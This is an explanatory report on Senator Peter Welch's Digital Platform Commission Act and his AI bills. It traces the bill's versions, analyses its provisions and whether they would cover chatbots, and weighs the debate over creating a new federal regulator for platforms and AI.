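# Senator Peter Welch, the Digital Platform Commission Act and his AI bills

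## Peter Welch and the origin of the Digital Platform Commission Act

Peter Welch is a Democratic senator from Vermont. Since 2022, he and Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, have promoted the Digital Platform Commission Act, a bill to create a federal regulator for online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. The 2023 version also covered services built on generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request. Welch has also proposed two narrower AI bills. The AI CONSENT Act would require companies to get permission before training AI on personal data, and the TRAIN Act would help copyright owners find out whether a developer had used their works.

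Welch is a lawyer who served in the Vermont Senate before he was elected to Congress. He was Vermont's only member of the House of Representatives from January 2007 to January 2023, when he took over the Senate seat of the retiring Patrick Leahy.

Welch's committee posts matter because committees decide whether a bill gets a hearing and a vote, and most bills get neither. In the House, he sat on Energy and Commerce in 2009–2010 and again from 2013 until he left. That committee handles consumer protection and communications, and his 2022 platform bill went there first. His first Senate assignments, reported in January 2023, were Agriculture, Commerce, Judiciary and Rules (VTDigger, 2023). He has stayed on Judiciary, which deals with copyright and antitrust law. On Commerce, he joined the subcommittees for consumer protection and for communications, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's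 *Commerce Committee Announces Subcommittee Memberships*. He left Commerce in January 2025 for a seat on Finance, as he announced in *Senator Welch to Join Finance Committee in 119th Congress* (Office of Senator Peter Welch, 2025). In the current Congress, he is also the senior Democrat on Judiciary's Constitution subcommittee, according to his office's *Welch to Serve as Ranking Member of Rural Development and Energy Subcommittee*.

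### Independent commissions and the two-year clock

Welch and Bennet want the agency to be an independent regulatory commission. A group of commissioners runs this kind of agency, unlike an ordinary department, which has a single secretary. The president nominates the commissioners, the Senate confirms them for fixed terms, and the law usually limits how many may belong to one party. Congress assigns the commission an industry or a set of statutes, and the commission writes binding rules, investigates companies and penalizes violations. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) does this for broadcasting and telephone service, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for the securities markets.

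The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees most of the economy, not only digital platforms. It enforces laws against unfair competition and against the deceptive or unfair treatment of consumers, and it shares antitrust enforcement with the Department of Justice. Bennet, the bill's sponsor, argued for a separate commission by pointing to the limits of those two agencies. In *Bennet Introduces Landmark Legislation to Establish Federal Commission to Oversee Digital Platforms* (2022), written to promote the bill, the Office of Senator Michael Bennet praised the agencies' work but said that they lacked expert staff and money, and that existing statutes left them reacting to one case at a time.

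A bill expires if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. Its sponsors can introduce it again, but it gets a new number and starts over in committee. The 117th Congress covered 2021 and 2022, and the 118th covered 2023 and 2024. The current one, the 119th, began on January 3, 2025, and ends in early January 2027.

### From a 2019 book to two bills

The proposal has its roots in *The Case for the Digital Platform Act*, a May 2019 book in which Feld (2019) called for a law written specifically for digital platforms. Harold Feld is senior vice president of Public Knowledge, a Washington advocacy group that works on communications and technology policy. The group published the book jointly with the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, and presented it at the book's launch as a review of many possible policies and a road map for regulation. Tom Wheeler,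 a former chairman of the FCC, wrote the foreword.

Wheeler also developed a plan with Phil Verveer and Gene Kimmelman, which Harvard's Shorenstein Center published. The agency they proposed would draw its authority from two old common law principles, the duty of care and the duty to deal. The duty of care requires a business to take reasonable steps against harm its products may cause. The duty to deal requires a business that controls something essential to let others use it on fair terms. The agency would develop enforceable codes of behavior with the companies but could also act without them.

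Both ideas appear in the legislation. Under the 2023 text, the new regulator should base its policies on the duty of care and the duty to deal. Since 2022 the bill has also included a Code Council, an advisory body that would draft codes and technical standards for the regulator to consider. Feld's book is therefore only one of the bill's sources. When Public Knowledge welcomed Welch's bill, it traced the bill's regulatory concepts to Feld, which is fair, though an advocacy group has its own reasons to claim credit for a bill. It also credited the advocacy of several colleagues, including Kimmelman, its former president.

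Bennet introduced the first Digital Platform Commission Act in the Senate on May 12, 2022. LegiScan, a legislation database, lists it as S. 4201 in *Digital Platform Commission Act* (2022), with Bennet as the only sponsor. His office described it as the first bill in Congress to propose an expert body with comprehensive authority over digital platforms. It compared the proposed body to agencies Congress had created when industries outgrew the existing rules: the Food and Drug Administration in 1906, the FCC in 1934 and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 financial crisis. Wheeler, Verveer and Feld all endorsed the bill, but they had developed much of the thinking behind it, so their support is less independent than their titles suggest. The Yale economist Fiona Scott Morton and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, also endorsed it.

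Welch introduced the proposal in the House a week later, on May 19, as H.R. 7858. Public Knowledge called the two bills "nearly identical," and the definition of a digital platform that MeriTalk, a trade publication, quoted from Welch's office matches the one in Bennet's summary word for word. In a press release archived by Vote Smart, Welch named the FCC and the SEC as his models. He complained that large technology companies had raised their revenue by amplifying conspiracy theories and disinformation. "Congress has for too long taken a hands-off approach to Big Tech," he said. He did not mention AI, and the algorithms he worried about in 2022 were those that decide which posts people see.

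Welch sponsored the House bill that year but had no formal part in the Senate bill, because only senators can sponsor Senate bills. Later accounts tend to blur these roles. LegiScan's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022* (2022) attributes the House bill to "Sen. Peter Welch," a title he did not yet hold. The House sent H.R. 7858 to the Energy and Commerce, Ways and Means, and Small Business committees. Feld urged Energy and Commerce to hold hearings quickly, but the record shows no action after the referral. The Senate bill likewise stalled in the Commerce Committee. Both bills expired with the 117th Congress on January 3, 2023, the day Welch became a senator.

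### The 2023 version

On May 16, 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT to the public, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that he favored regulation and a new agency for AI. On May 18, Bennet reintroduced his bill as S. 1671, this time with Welch as his co-sponsor in the Senate.

The hearing probably did little to shape the bill, though Axios reported that it had given Bennet's idea momentum. Nextgov's *Senators Introduce Bill to Create Digital and AI Oversight Agency* (2023) notes that Bennet had already introduced two other AI measures in the preceding weeks, one for a cabinet-level task force on AI policy and another requiring agencies to appoint officials to oversee emerging technology. The agency the two senators had in mind was also still a regulator for platforms, with AI added to its work, while Altman was talking about a regulator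 for AI.

The sponsors emphasized different things. In the announcement, Bennet spoke of making sure that "AI tools and digital platforms operate in the public interest," while Welch wanted "comprehensive oversight of social media companies." Welch had made much the same argument in the House a year earlier.

The Office of Senator Michael Bennet published a summary of each version, the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022 Section-by-Section Summary* (2022) and the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* (2023). The two are similar enough that the changes are easy to see. The design of the agency stayed the same, and nearly everything new concerned algorithms or children.

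| Subject | 2022 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic process | A computation, including one that uses AI, that determines how a platform presents information to users | Adds computations that make decisions or generate content |
| Digital platform | A service that connects users with one another or with sellers, or that sells directly online | Adds an explicit mention of content that algorithms mainly generate |
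| Possible rules for the most important platforms | Fair and transparent algorithms, public risk assessments of harmful content, third-party audits | Adds auditing and explainability of algorithms, and extends the risk assessments to harms from algorithms |
| Code Council | Proposes codes and technical standards | Adds transparency and accountability standards for algorithms |
| Children | No specific code | Adds an age-appropriate design code and age verification standards |

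The first version of the bill, in 2022, already covered AI systems that ranked posts or search results. It left out AI that wrote the posts or made decisions about people, and the 2023 version added both by widening the definition of an algorithmic process. The new wording in the definition of a digital platform probably changed less. The 2022 version already covered companies that offered their own services directly online, so it might have applied to a chatbot company anyway, and the 2023 wording mostly removed the doubt.

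The law firm Akin, in *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023), wrote that the amended bill would require certain platforms to audit their algorithms and publicly assess the risks. The official text, the U.S. Congress' *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023), is weaker. It requires the Commission to decide, within 180 days of the Senate confirming a third commissioner, whether to make such rules for the platforms it has designated as systemically important, so the Commission could decline to make them. The 2022 bill had already listed risk assessments and outside audits as possible rules, and the 2023 bill applied them to algorithms.

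Within the same 180 days, the Commission would have to adopt a binding design code that set design and privacy standards and listed prohibited features and data practices. The Commission would choose which companies had to comply. Axios compared the proposed code to those in Britain and California. For age verification, the bill would only require the Commission to begin developing standards by that deadline.

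The argument for all this appeared in a new passage in the bill's findings, the preamble in which Congress states its reasons. According to this passage, generative AI threatens to magnify harms the bill already attributes to platforms, such as disinformation, addiction and the loss of privacy. On this view, the same regulator can deal with both platforms and AI.

### The letter to Schumer and the end of S. 1671

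In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began a series of closed-door meetings on AI policy called the AI Insight Forums. After the first one, Bennet (2023) wrote to him that a new federal agency was now needed and proposed creating it through his bill with Welch.

Bennet and Welch signed a second letter on January 23, 2024, with Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina (Bennet, Welch and colleagues, 2024). Warren and Graham had a competing bill, the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. The four told Schumer that piecemeal regulation of technology had failed. They wrote that separate laws on privacy, competition or online safety would leave gaps in enforcement, and that spreading oversight across several agencies would give very large companies a fragmented system to exploit. They also warned that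 "it would be a mistake to fixate on AI" and ignore the rest of the industry.

Graham's signature was the most newsworthy part of the letter. Axios had predicted in 2023 that Republicans would resist a new agency, but Graham, a senior Republican, was asking for one. He was doing so on behalf of his own bill with Warren, and signing the letter did not make him a supporter of S. 1671. The letter endorsed a new agency without choosing between the two bills' designs. *Bennet, Graham, Warren, Welch Urge Leader Schumer to Establish New Agency* (2024), from Bennet's office, presented the bills side by side.

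S. 1671 never left committee. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023) records no later action. Welch, a sponsor of the bill, sat on the committee throughout. The bill died when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, the same month he left the committee.

### The revival in 2026

In late September 2026, Keith (2026) reported in *Sens. Welch, Bennet Bill Would Create ‘Digital FCC’* that Welch and Bennet were reviving the proposal. Its text may change, as it did when the bill was revived in 2023, so the provisions of S. 1671 are only a guide to the new version. Any bill from the current Congress will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

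In September 2026, there was a loud public argument over whether to slow the development of the most capable AI systems. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. That month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed an accord on the safety of frontier models, one of several voluntary measures. Since the Senate would not fast-track those bills, it was unlikely to create a new agency at the request of two Democrats in the few months it had left.

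Bennet, Welch's partner on the proposal, entered the race for governor of Colorado in April 2025 as the favorite. A win would have taken him out of the Senate and could have left Welch to carry the proposal without him. Bennet lost the Democratic primary on June 30, 2026, to Phil Weiser, the attorney general who had endorsed his platform bill four years earlier. Weiser won the general election in November, as Paul (2026) reported in *Democrat Phil Weiser easily beats Republican Victor Marx*. Bennet returned to Washington, and The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that his Senate term ends in early 2029 and that it was unclear whether he would run again. Welch's term ends at the same time, which leaves both original sponsors in office for the entire next Congress.

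## What the proposed commission could do

S. 1671, the 2023 version of the Digital Platform Commission Act, would create an agency and leave most of the rules to it. Until the Commission wrote those rules, platforms would have to do little more than give the government information on request. The effect on an AI company would therefore depend on what the commissioners chose to do and whether the bill's definitions gave them authority over it.

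### Commissioners, staff and money

Bennet told the Senate in June 2023 that he and Welch were proposing "an FCC for digital platforms," according to the Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *On Senate Floor, Bennet Makes the Case for a New Federal Body* (2023). The commission's structure would closely resemble the FCC's. Under the bill text published by the U.S. Congress, the president would appoint five commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation, and choose one as chair. Each would serve for five years and could stay on until a successor took office. No party could hold more than three seats, and three commissioners would make a quorum.

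The bill does not stagger the first terms. If the Senate confirmed all five commissioners together, their terms would end together, and one president could replace the whole Commission.

Commissioners could not hold any other job. Commissioners, Commission employees and their immediate families could not work for or own shares in a company with a significant stake in the business the Commission regulates, or in that company's direct competitors. The Commission could waive this rule for an employee whose interest was minimal, but not for a commissioner, and it would have to publish the waiver.

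The Commission would give hiring priority to people with backgrounds in fields such as computer science and data science. It could also train technically skilled volunteers to watch for violations. A research office of at least 20 employees would conduct studies and give grants to outside academics. A pilot program would let vetted nonprofit researchers with no financial stake study data the Commission had collected from platforms.

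The bill authorizes $4.05 billion over ten fiscal years: $100 million for 2023, $200 million for 2024, $300 million for 2025, $450 million for 2026 and $500 million for each year from 2027 through 2032. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in separate bills. Four of the ten years have passed, so a revived bill would need a new schedule.

The Commission would have to sign agreements with the FCC, the FTC and the Department of Justice on how to divide overlapping work. Any federal agency investigating how platforms affect consumers, competition or democracy would have to consult the Commission. After at least five years, a ten-person panel would study the Commission's record and recommend whether it should continue. The president would choose two of the panel's members, and the party leaders in Congress would choose the other eight.

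### Whether the bill covers a chatbot

The Commission would have jurisdiction over digital platforms that operate in the United States or serve people there. The bill covers AI through its definition of an algorithmic process, which the sponsors widened in 2023 to include generated content and automated decisions. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law-firm blog, noted that the definition is broad. It has no exception for systems in which a person makes the final decision, and it is not limited to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. European data protection law and Colorado's privacy act are narrower.

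The Commission would have authority over a company that uses an algorithmic process only if the company also runs a digital platform. A hospital's internal diagnostic software would therefore fall outside the bill, however powerful it was.

It is less clear whether the bill covers chatbots. It defines a digital platform as an online service that acts as an intermediary "between users" and between users and either outside sellers or the service itself. What the service offers may include "content primarily generated by algorithmic processes," which fairly describes a chatbot's answers. But read strictly, the "and" after "between users" means the service must also connect users with one another, which a simple chatbot doesn't do because it connects one person with software.

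Anna Lenhart, a policy fellow at George Washington University, noticed this within months. She wrote in *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)* (2023) that a service in which one user uses a chatbot "may evade coverage." The 2022 definition, which she had quoted a few months earlier in *Federal AI Legislation* (2023), contained the same "and." The sponsors probably did not intend the gap, because Senator Michael Bennet's office wrote "or" at this point in its summary of the bill.

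Other parts of the text also favor the broader reading. The bill exempts companies for which online sales are a trivial part of their business, such as a supermarket chain with a small web shop. A web shop does not connect its customers with one another, so it would not need an exemption under the strict reading. Under the same passage, an online business that a company runs as a separable unit "shall be considered a digital platform," whether or not its users interact. A court would probably conclude that a chatbot is a digital platform, but a chatbot company would have a credible argument against it.

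The bill also exempts small platform businesses, which the Small Business Administration would define, and news organizations that produce their own reporting.

The extra rules for systemically important digital platforms are less likely to apply to a chatbot. To qualify, a platform must be open to the public, do business mainly across state or national borders, and have significant economic, social or political effects nationwide. A popular chatbot would easily meet these criteria. But a platform must also have "significant engagement among users," for example in groups or through posts that other people can see, which a chatbot probably lacks.

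A chatbot could have hundreds of millions of users and still not qualify, because the bill mentions the number of daily users only as possible evidence of nationwide effects. Group chats or shared conversations might make it qualify, but the company could leave those features out. A search engine could avoid coverage in the same way, which is odd for a bill aimed at the largest technology companies.

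The European Union took a simpler approach. In August 2026 it classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reported that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be classified this way and that OpenAI had four months to comply. The EU's threshold is 45 million monthly users, and ChatGPT had reported 159 million, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. Under S. 1671, ChatGPT might not qualify for the strictest rules.

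The Commission could make rules for any digital platform, adjusted to the platform's size and dominance. One of its stated purposes is to ensure that platforms' algorithmic processes are "fair, transparent, and safe." It could also apply the design code for children to a chatbot. The Commission could choose not to regulate a whole class of platforms, based on their size, revenue or other attributes, and reverse that decision later.

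### What the Commission must do and what it may do

Several of the bill's best-known provisions are optional. The 180 days in the table run from the third commissioner's confirmation.

| Subject | What the Commission must do | Who would be covered |
|---|---|---|
| Age-appropriate design code | Adopt a binding code within 180 days | Companies the Commission selects |
| Age verification | Begin developing standards within 180 days | Not specified |
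| Moving data between services (portability) and exchanging data between them (interoperability) | Decide within 180 days whether to make rules | Systemically important platforms |
| Fairness, auditing and explainability of algorithms | Decide within 180 days whether to make rules | Systemically important platforms |
| Public risk assessments of harmful content, with outside audits | Decide within 180 days whether to make rules | Systemically important platforms |
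| Disclosure of terms of service and content moderation policies | Decide within 180 days whether to make rules | Systemically important platforms |
| Access for people with disabilities | Decide within 180 days whether to make rules | Systemically important platforms |

Many summaries of the bill blur this difference. Fung wrote in CNN's *US senator introduces bill to create a federal agency to regulate AI* that it "would create requirements" for audits and risk assessments, much as Akin did. The sponsors encouraged this reading with a short summary, quoted by Nextgov, that listed "requirements for algorithmic accountability, audits and explainability" among the Commission's powers. Bennet's office was more exact in its longer summary, writing that the Commission would decide whether to issue the rules. Consumer Finance Monitor was also careful, writing that the largest platforms "could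 face new rules."

The distinction would matter most under commissioners who disliked regulation. They could hold one vote, decline to make any of the optional rules, and still comply with the law. Their successors could reverse that choice, because the Commission would also have a general power to make rules for systemically important platforms at any time.

The bill is less clear about whether the Commission must designate systemically important platforms. One subsection provides that it "may" designate them, and the next that it "shall" designate any platform that meets the criteria. MeriTalk reported that the bill would "mandate" designation, which is a reasonable reading. But no platform could meet the criteria until the Commission had defined "significant nationwide" effects in a separate rule, and the bill sets no deadline for that rule. The Commission might therefore have to vote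 on rules for systemically important platforms before it had named any.

### How a code would become a rule

A consumer group that wants platforms to label AI-generated images could petition the Commission to start what the bill calls the code process. A platform could also petition, and the Code Council could vote in favor of starting the process. The Commission would make the final decision on whether to start it, although Bennet's office wrote that the Council could do so itself.

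The Council would then draft the code. Six of its 18 members would represent digital platforms or their trade associations, and at least three of those six would represent systemically important platforms. Another six would come from public interest groups, universities and other noncommercial backgrounds. The last six would be technical experts in fields such as engineering, machine learning and media studies. The 12 members from outside the industry could not have a financial interest in online services unless it was minimal and the Commission waived the restriction.

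The Commission's chair would appoint the Council's members to three-year terms, with the Commission's approval. An industry member and a public interest member would serve as the Council's chair and vice chair. The bill does not specify whether the Council would decide by simple majority. Under that rule, the six industry members would need four allies to pass a measure, and ten opponents would be enough to defeat them.

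While drafting the labeling code, the Council would have to accept comments from anyone interested and publish the record. It would have to vote on a recommendation between 180 and 360 days after the process began. Members who disagreed could send the Commission their own views.

Next, the Commission would take public comments for 45 to 90 days. If it opened the comment period immediately, comments would close between August 14 and March 27 of the following year. The commissioners would then adopt, change or reject the code and publish their reasons. The bill sets no deadline for that decision. Bennet's office described the 45 to 90 days as the time limit for it, but in the bill they apply only to the comments.

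An adopted code would still have to go through ordinary federal rulemaking. The Commission would publish a proposed rule and take comments again before issuing a final one. Including the Council's consultation, the public would have three chances to comment on the same code. This process would give companies and critics time to find mistakes, but it is slow for a technology that changes every few months. The Commission could save time by making a rule without the Council, so the Council could influence rules but not veto them.

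Once the rule was in force, a platform could petition for an exemption. The petition would lapse if the Commission did not grant it within 18 months, or 21 with an extension. If the Commission agreed not to apply a rule, state commissions could not apply it either. The bill has no general clause on whether federal law would override state law (preemption). The Commission would have to review each code at least every five years.

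The design code for children would have a shorter process. The Commission would write the draft itself, which would avoid the Council's minimum of 180 days, but it would still need a comment period of at least 45 days. That leaves at most 135 days to draft the code, decide on it and finish a federal rulemaking. The Commission would probably miss the deadline, especially since it might have no staff when the time starts to run.

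### Investigations, lawsuits and mergers

The Commission could demand "full and complete information" from platforms and the companies that control them, including how data moves through their systems. Anyone could file a complaint, even if they had not been directly harmed. The Commission would forward it to the platform, which could settle the matter by compensating the person who complained. Otherwise the Commission would investigate and issue an order within 180 days of the complaint. The order could require the platform to pay damages.

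People who claimed that a platform had harmed them could also sue in federal court without first going to the Commission. State attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents. Both could enforce the Commission's rules as well as the statute, so companies would still face lawsuits under those rules even if a later Commission stopped enforcing them.

A company could challenge the Commission's decisions in a federal appeals court within 30 days. Bennet's office wrote that appeals would go to district courts, one level lower, which is another mistake in its summary.

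The Commission could also advise on mergers. Companies planning large mergers already have to notify the FTC and the Department of Justice, which check whether the deal would harm competition. If either company was a systemically important platform, the Commission would also receive the filing and could recommend for or against the deal based on any of its own purposes. Those agencies would have to give the recommendation "substantial weight" and could reject a merger on that basis even if it broke no antitrust law.

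If a social network wanted to buy a chain of local newspapers, the two might hardly compete, which would make an ordinary antitrust case difficult. The Commission could still object, because one of its purposes is to promote "a diversity of views at the local, State, and national levels." The antitrust agencies would make the final decision and could reject the Commission's recommendation after weighing it.

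### Penalties for a company with $10 billion in revenue

The Commission could order a company to stop a violation or repay its victims, and it or the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the order. A platform that knowingly violated the law would also owe a civil penalty. The Commission would set the amount at a level meant to deter future violations, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate offense. A platform's penalties in any one year could not exceed 15 percent of its global revenue in the previous year.

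The Commission could require annual reports from systemically important platforms. A company that failed to file one would owe a separate penalty of $10,000 a day for the first 30 days, or $300,000 in total, which is 0.003 percent of this company's revenue. From the 31st day, the Commission could choose how much to charge for each further day, up to 1 percent of yearly global revenue, which is $100 million for this company.

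The wording does not make clear whether the 1 percent limits each day's charge or the total. If it limits each day's charge, the company could owe another $1.5 billion after 15 more days. The 15 percent cap might not limit this amount, because it covers only the penalties for knowing violations.

Another weakness is that the bill's provisions on the Commission's own orders and civil penalties mention only violations of the Act, whereas private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can enforce "the rules promulgated under this Act." Almost all of a platform's duties would come from those rules. A court might well treat breaking a rule as breaking the Act, but a company facing a billion-dollar penalty would be sure to argue otherwise.

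### What the bill leaves out

S. 1671 has no licensing system for AI, although Altman had suggested at his Senate hearing that a new agency could license AI companies. Fung reported that the bill did not explicitly provide for licensing and that, according to a Bennet aide, it directed the Commission to design suitable rules for the industry. The bill uses the word "licensee" once, in a sentence about sending out investigation reports. The word is probably left over from the law that created the FCC, which licenses broadcasters.

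Developers would not need approval before releasing a model. The Commission's authority would cover online services that people use, so the bill gives it no clear power over a model still in training or kept for internal use. Its algorithm rules might require audits of a chatbot already on the market. It is uncertain whether the Commission could use its general rulemaking power to require tests before release, and a company would have good grounds to challenge such a rule.

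The bill also sets fixed terms for commissioners and limits each party's seats, but it does not expressly restrict the president's power to remove commissioners early. Neither do the laws that created the FCC and the SEC, Welch's two models. The FTC's statute allows the president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

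## Who should regulate AI: a new commission, existing agencies or the states

S. 1671 would leave most decisions to commissioners whom no president has yet chosen. Welch and Bennet see that as a strength because they think Congress is too slow to make them itself. Welch made this argument on October 31, 2023, on a panel with Bennet and Tom Wheeler, the former FCC chairman whose ideas had influenced the bill (Brookings Institution transcript, *Techlash*, 2023). President Biden had signed an executive order on AI the day before, and the moderator, New York Times reporter Cecilia Kang, asked why the senators wanted a new agency instead of expanding existing ones.

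### Speed

Welch answered that Congress "simply can't keep up" with what technology companies were doing to privacy, competition and children's mental health. In 2013 he and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican then also in the House, started a working group on privacy, and ten years later Congress still had not passed a general privacy law. He wanted Congress to define the public interest as best it could and leave the daily work to a "well-staffed, well-resourced agency." Bennet said that even if Congress did pass a privacy law, it would never get around to antitrust or foreign interference.

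Welch also wanted the government involved in AI from the start, to avoid repeating what he saw as the mistake of Section 230. That 1996 law protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post, and he said it had given the industry "a carte blanche."

As in 2022, he named the FCC and the SEC as precedents, and he added the FTC. These agencies show that Congress can create expert regulators for new industries, but not that those regulators stay up to date. Wheeler complained on the same panel that he had run the FCC under a law written in 1934, before television was common. A new law would also become outdated, and the 2023 bill's test for systemically important platforms already fits ChatGPT badly.

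The Commission would not be especially fast either. If it used the Code Council, at least 225 days would pass before an ordinary rulemaking could begin, though that is still much faster than Congress has been on privacy. Getting the bill through Congress would be the bigger difficulty. Congress has been unable to agree on privacy, so it may not agree to create a regulator that covers privacy and other issues too.

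Michael Nelson of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who had worked on telecommunications law in the Clinton White House, spoke from the audience and put the chance of a comprehensive digital agency at one in a thousand. His team wrote a short, simple bill in 1994. Over the next two years, each part of the industry added language to hold back the others, and he said the lawsuits over the resulting act took another seven years. Kang asked whether any Republicans supported the senators' bill, and neither senator named one.

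### Existing agencies

Some critics on the left think the government should use the powers it already has. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the progressive magazine *The American Prospect*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) asked why anyone should panic "when you could just use existing laws." They were writing about the alarm over AI that September, not S. 1671. They also distrusted the industry's own proposals, calling a plan by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a self-regulatory standards body "cartelization."

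Google has instead favored what Kang described as a hub and spokes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, would be the hub, and existing regulators would apply its guidance in their own industries. Wheeler replied that NIST has expertise but cannot enforce anything. Bennet praised its work on atomic clocks but said it could not solve this problem.

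A new agency would also overlap with existing ones. The Commission, the FTC and the Justice Department could all act against a platform over the same conduct. The bill requires agreements between them, which would reduce the duplication but not eliminate it.

Antitrust cases show that existing law can reach the largest companies, but slowly and with uncertain results. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in 2020, and a judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had maintained an illegal monopoly. The FTC lost its case against Meta in November 2025. A spokesperson for Bennet's office also objected in 2022 that antitrust reform would not deal with algorithms that addict young people or with harmful content, according to TechTarget's *Policymaker proposes commission to oversee digital platforms*.

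Besides antitrust law, consumer protection law also applies to AI, and civil rights law covers some discrimination by automated systems. But these laws generally don't require an AI company to have its systems audited before something goes wrong. That is a good argument for new powers but a weaker one for a new agency, because Congress could give the same powers to the FTC. Welch said he preferred a new body because technology had "totally changed" the world, but that doesn't explain why an enlarged FTC would fail.

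### Expertise and capture

Kang asked how the government could hire AI experts when companies were offering them enormous salaries. Bennet admitted, "We can't afford the people that we need." He hoped some would come for the mission, as Wheeler had come to the FCC, and pointed to the bill's panel of outside experts, which would include people from the industry.

Marshall Van Alstyne, a professor of information systems at Boston University, supported more oversight but told TechTarget that the industry could outspend almost any public body. He suggested making companies more transparent to one another, so that rivals and startups with the necessary talent could report abuses. This might work when an abuse costs competitors money, as when a marketplace favors its own products, but it would work less well for harms that every company profits from. His point about spending also applies to the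 FTC, so it doesn't favor existing agencies over a new one. A specialized commission would at least make technical hiring one of its main tasks.

Hiring experts from the industry could solve the shortage but lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to regulate. Nelson cited capture, campaign money and rent-seeking (the pursuit of profit through government favors) as reasons for his pessimism. Welch mostly agreed. He called campaign finance an "existential challenge" for democracy and blamed the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which allowed unlimited political spending by corporations. Bennet replied that Congress had passed the Inflation Reduction Act, a major climate law, despite that kind of money.

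Bennet's example suggests the bill could pass, but it has little bearing on whether the Commission would stay independent of the companies afterward. The bill's protections include a ban on commissioners owning shares in the industry and a limit of six industry seats on the Code Council, but the bill has no general ban on commissioners taking industry jobs after they leave.

Technology companies have not always opposed a new agency. In January 2024, Welch questioned the chief executives of Meta, TikTok, X, Snap and Discord at a Judiciary Committee hearing on child safety. He told them that voluntary industry standards were "not enough" and that a new agency should do the work systematically and "with proper resources." According to his office's summary, *Welch Questions Big Tech CEOs During Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2024), the witnesses acknowledged the need for an independent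 regulator. That account comes from Welch's own staff, and agreeing with him at a hearing does not commit a company to supporting his bill.

### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire FTC commissioners without giving a reason, so the law that protected them from removal no longer has any force. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed Congress to protect members of independent commissions from being fired at will.

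Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president and be removable by the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the FTC powers that the Court counted as executive: issuing binding regulations, deciding cases itself and suing in federal court. The proposed commission would have much the same powers.

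S. 1671 does not expressly protect commissioners from removal, and if Welch and Bennet added such a protection, it probably would not hold up in court. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition," which a new agency would lack. Roberts also wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions," according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. A body that only did research for Congress might therefore keep its independence, but it could not regulate anyone.

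The limit of three seats per party would help little, because a president could fire both members from the other party and still have a quorum of three allies. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond with stricter quorum or voting rules. If the Commission needed four votes to act, for example, at least one would have to come from outside the largest party. But a president who opposed regulation could then stop the Commission's work by firing two people. Even under a president who supported regulation, the Commission would have to wait for the minority to agree and would lose some of the speed that Welch wants from it.

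Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, and the three dissenters all suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers without the protection. This complicates the case for S. 1671, which would also delegate broad powers. Its sponsors wrote it when they could still hope for a regulator with some independence from the White House. The Commission could still have expert staff and public procedures, but the president would control who led it.

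### Speech

In 2023, conservative critics attacked the bill as a threat to free speech. The Blaze's *Democratic Sens. Bennet and Welch seek to create new federal agency* warned that commissioners who disliked how Elon Musk ran Twitter could designate it systemically important and impose rules on it. It also objected that the Code Council would include experts on disinformation, and quoted the lawyer Harmeet Dhillon, a former member of the Republican National Committee, who called the bill "unconstitutional, also evil and stupid."

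The bill does not expressly give the Commission power to delete posts, and its listed rules on content mainly concern disclosure and audits. The First Amendment would also limit the Commission. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court explained that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected speech.

Still, the critics are right that the bill is concerned with content, since its findings list hate speech and disinformation among the harms. On the Brookings panel, Bennet said he and others were writing to companies about falsehoods about Israel and Gaza on their platforms. He did not explain how the Commission would avoid pressuring companies to remove lawful posts. Welch talked more about children and small businesses, issues that are easier to regulate without judging what people say.

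The Blaze assumed that Biden would choose the commissioners. In 2026 Donald Trump would choose them, and after *Slaughter* he could fire any who resisted him. Democrats now have as much reason as Republicans to worry about the bill's vaguer powers over content. A revised bill could answer much of the objection by limiting the Commission to requiring disclosure and expressly barring it from penalizing lawful speech.

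### Rival plans in Congress

| Plan | What it would regulate | When the government would act | Welch's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Platform Commission Act | Online platforms, probably including chatbots | Mostly once a service is available to the public | Sponsor |
| Graham–Warren bill | The largest online platforms | While a company operates, through a license it could lose | Signed a joint letter with its sponsors |
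| Sanders–Casar bill | Advanced AI systems | During development and before deployment | No known public position |
| 2026 Senate draft | The most capable AI models | Before release | No known public position |

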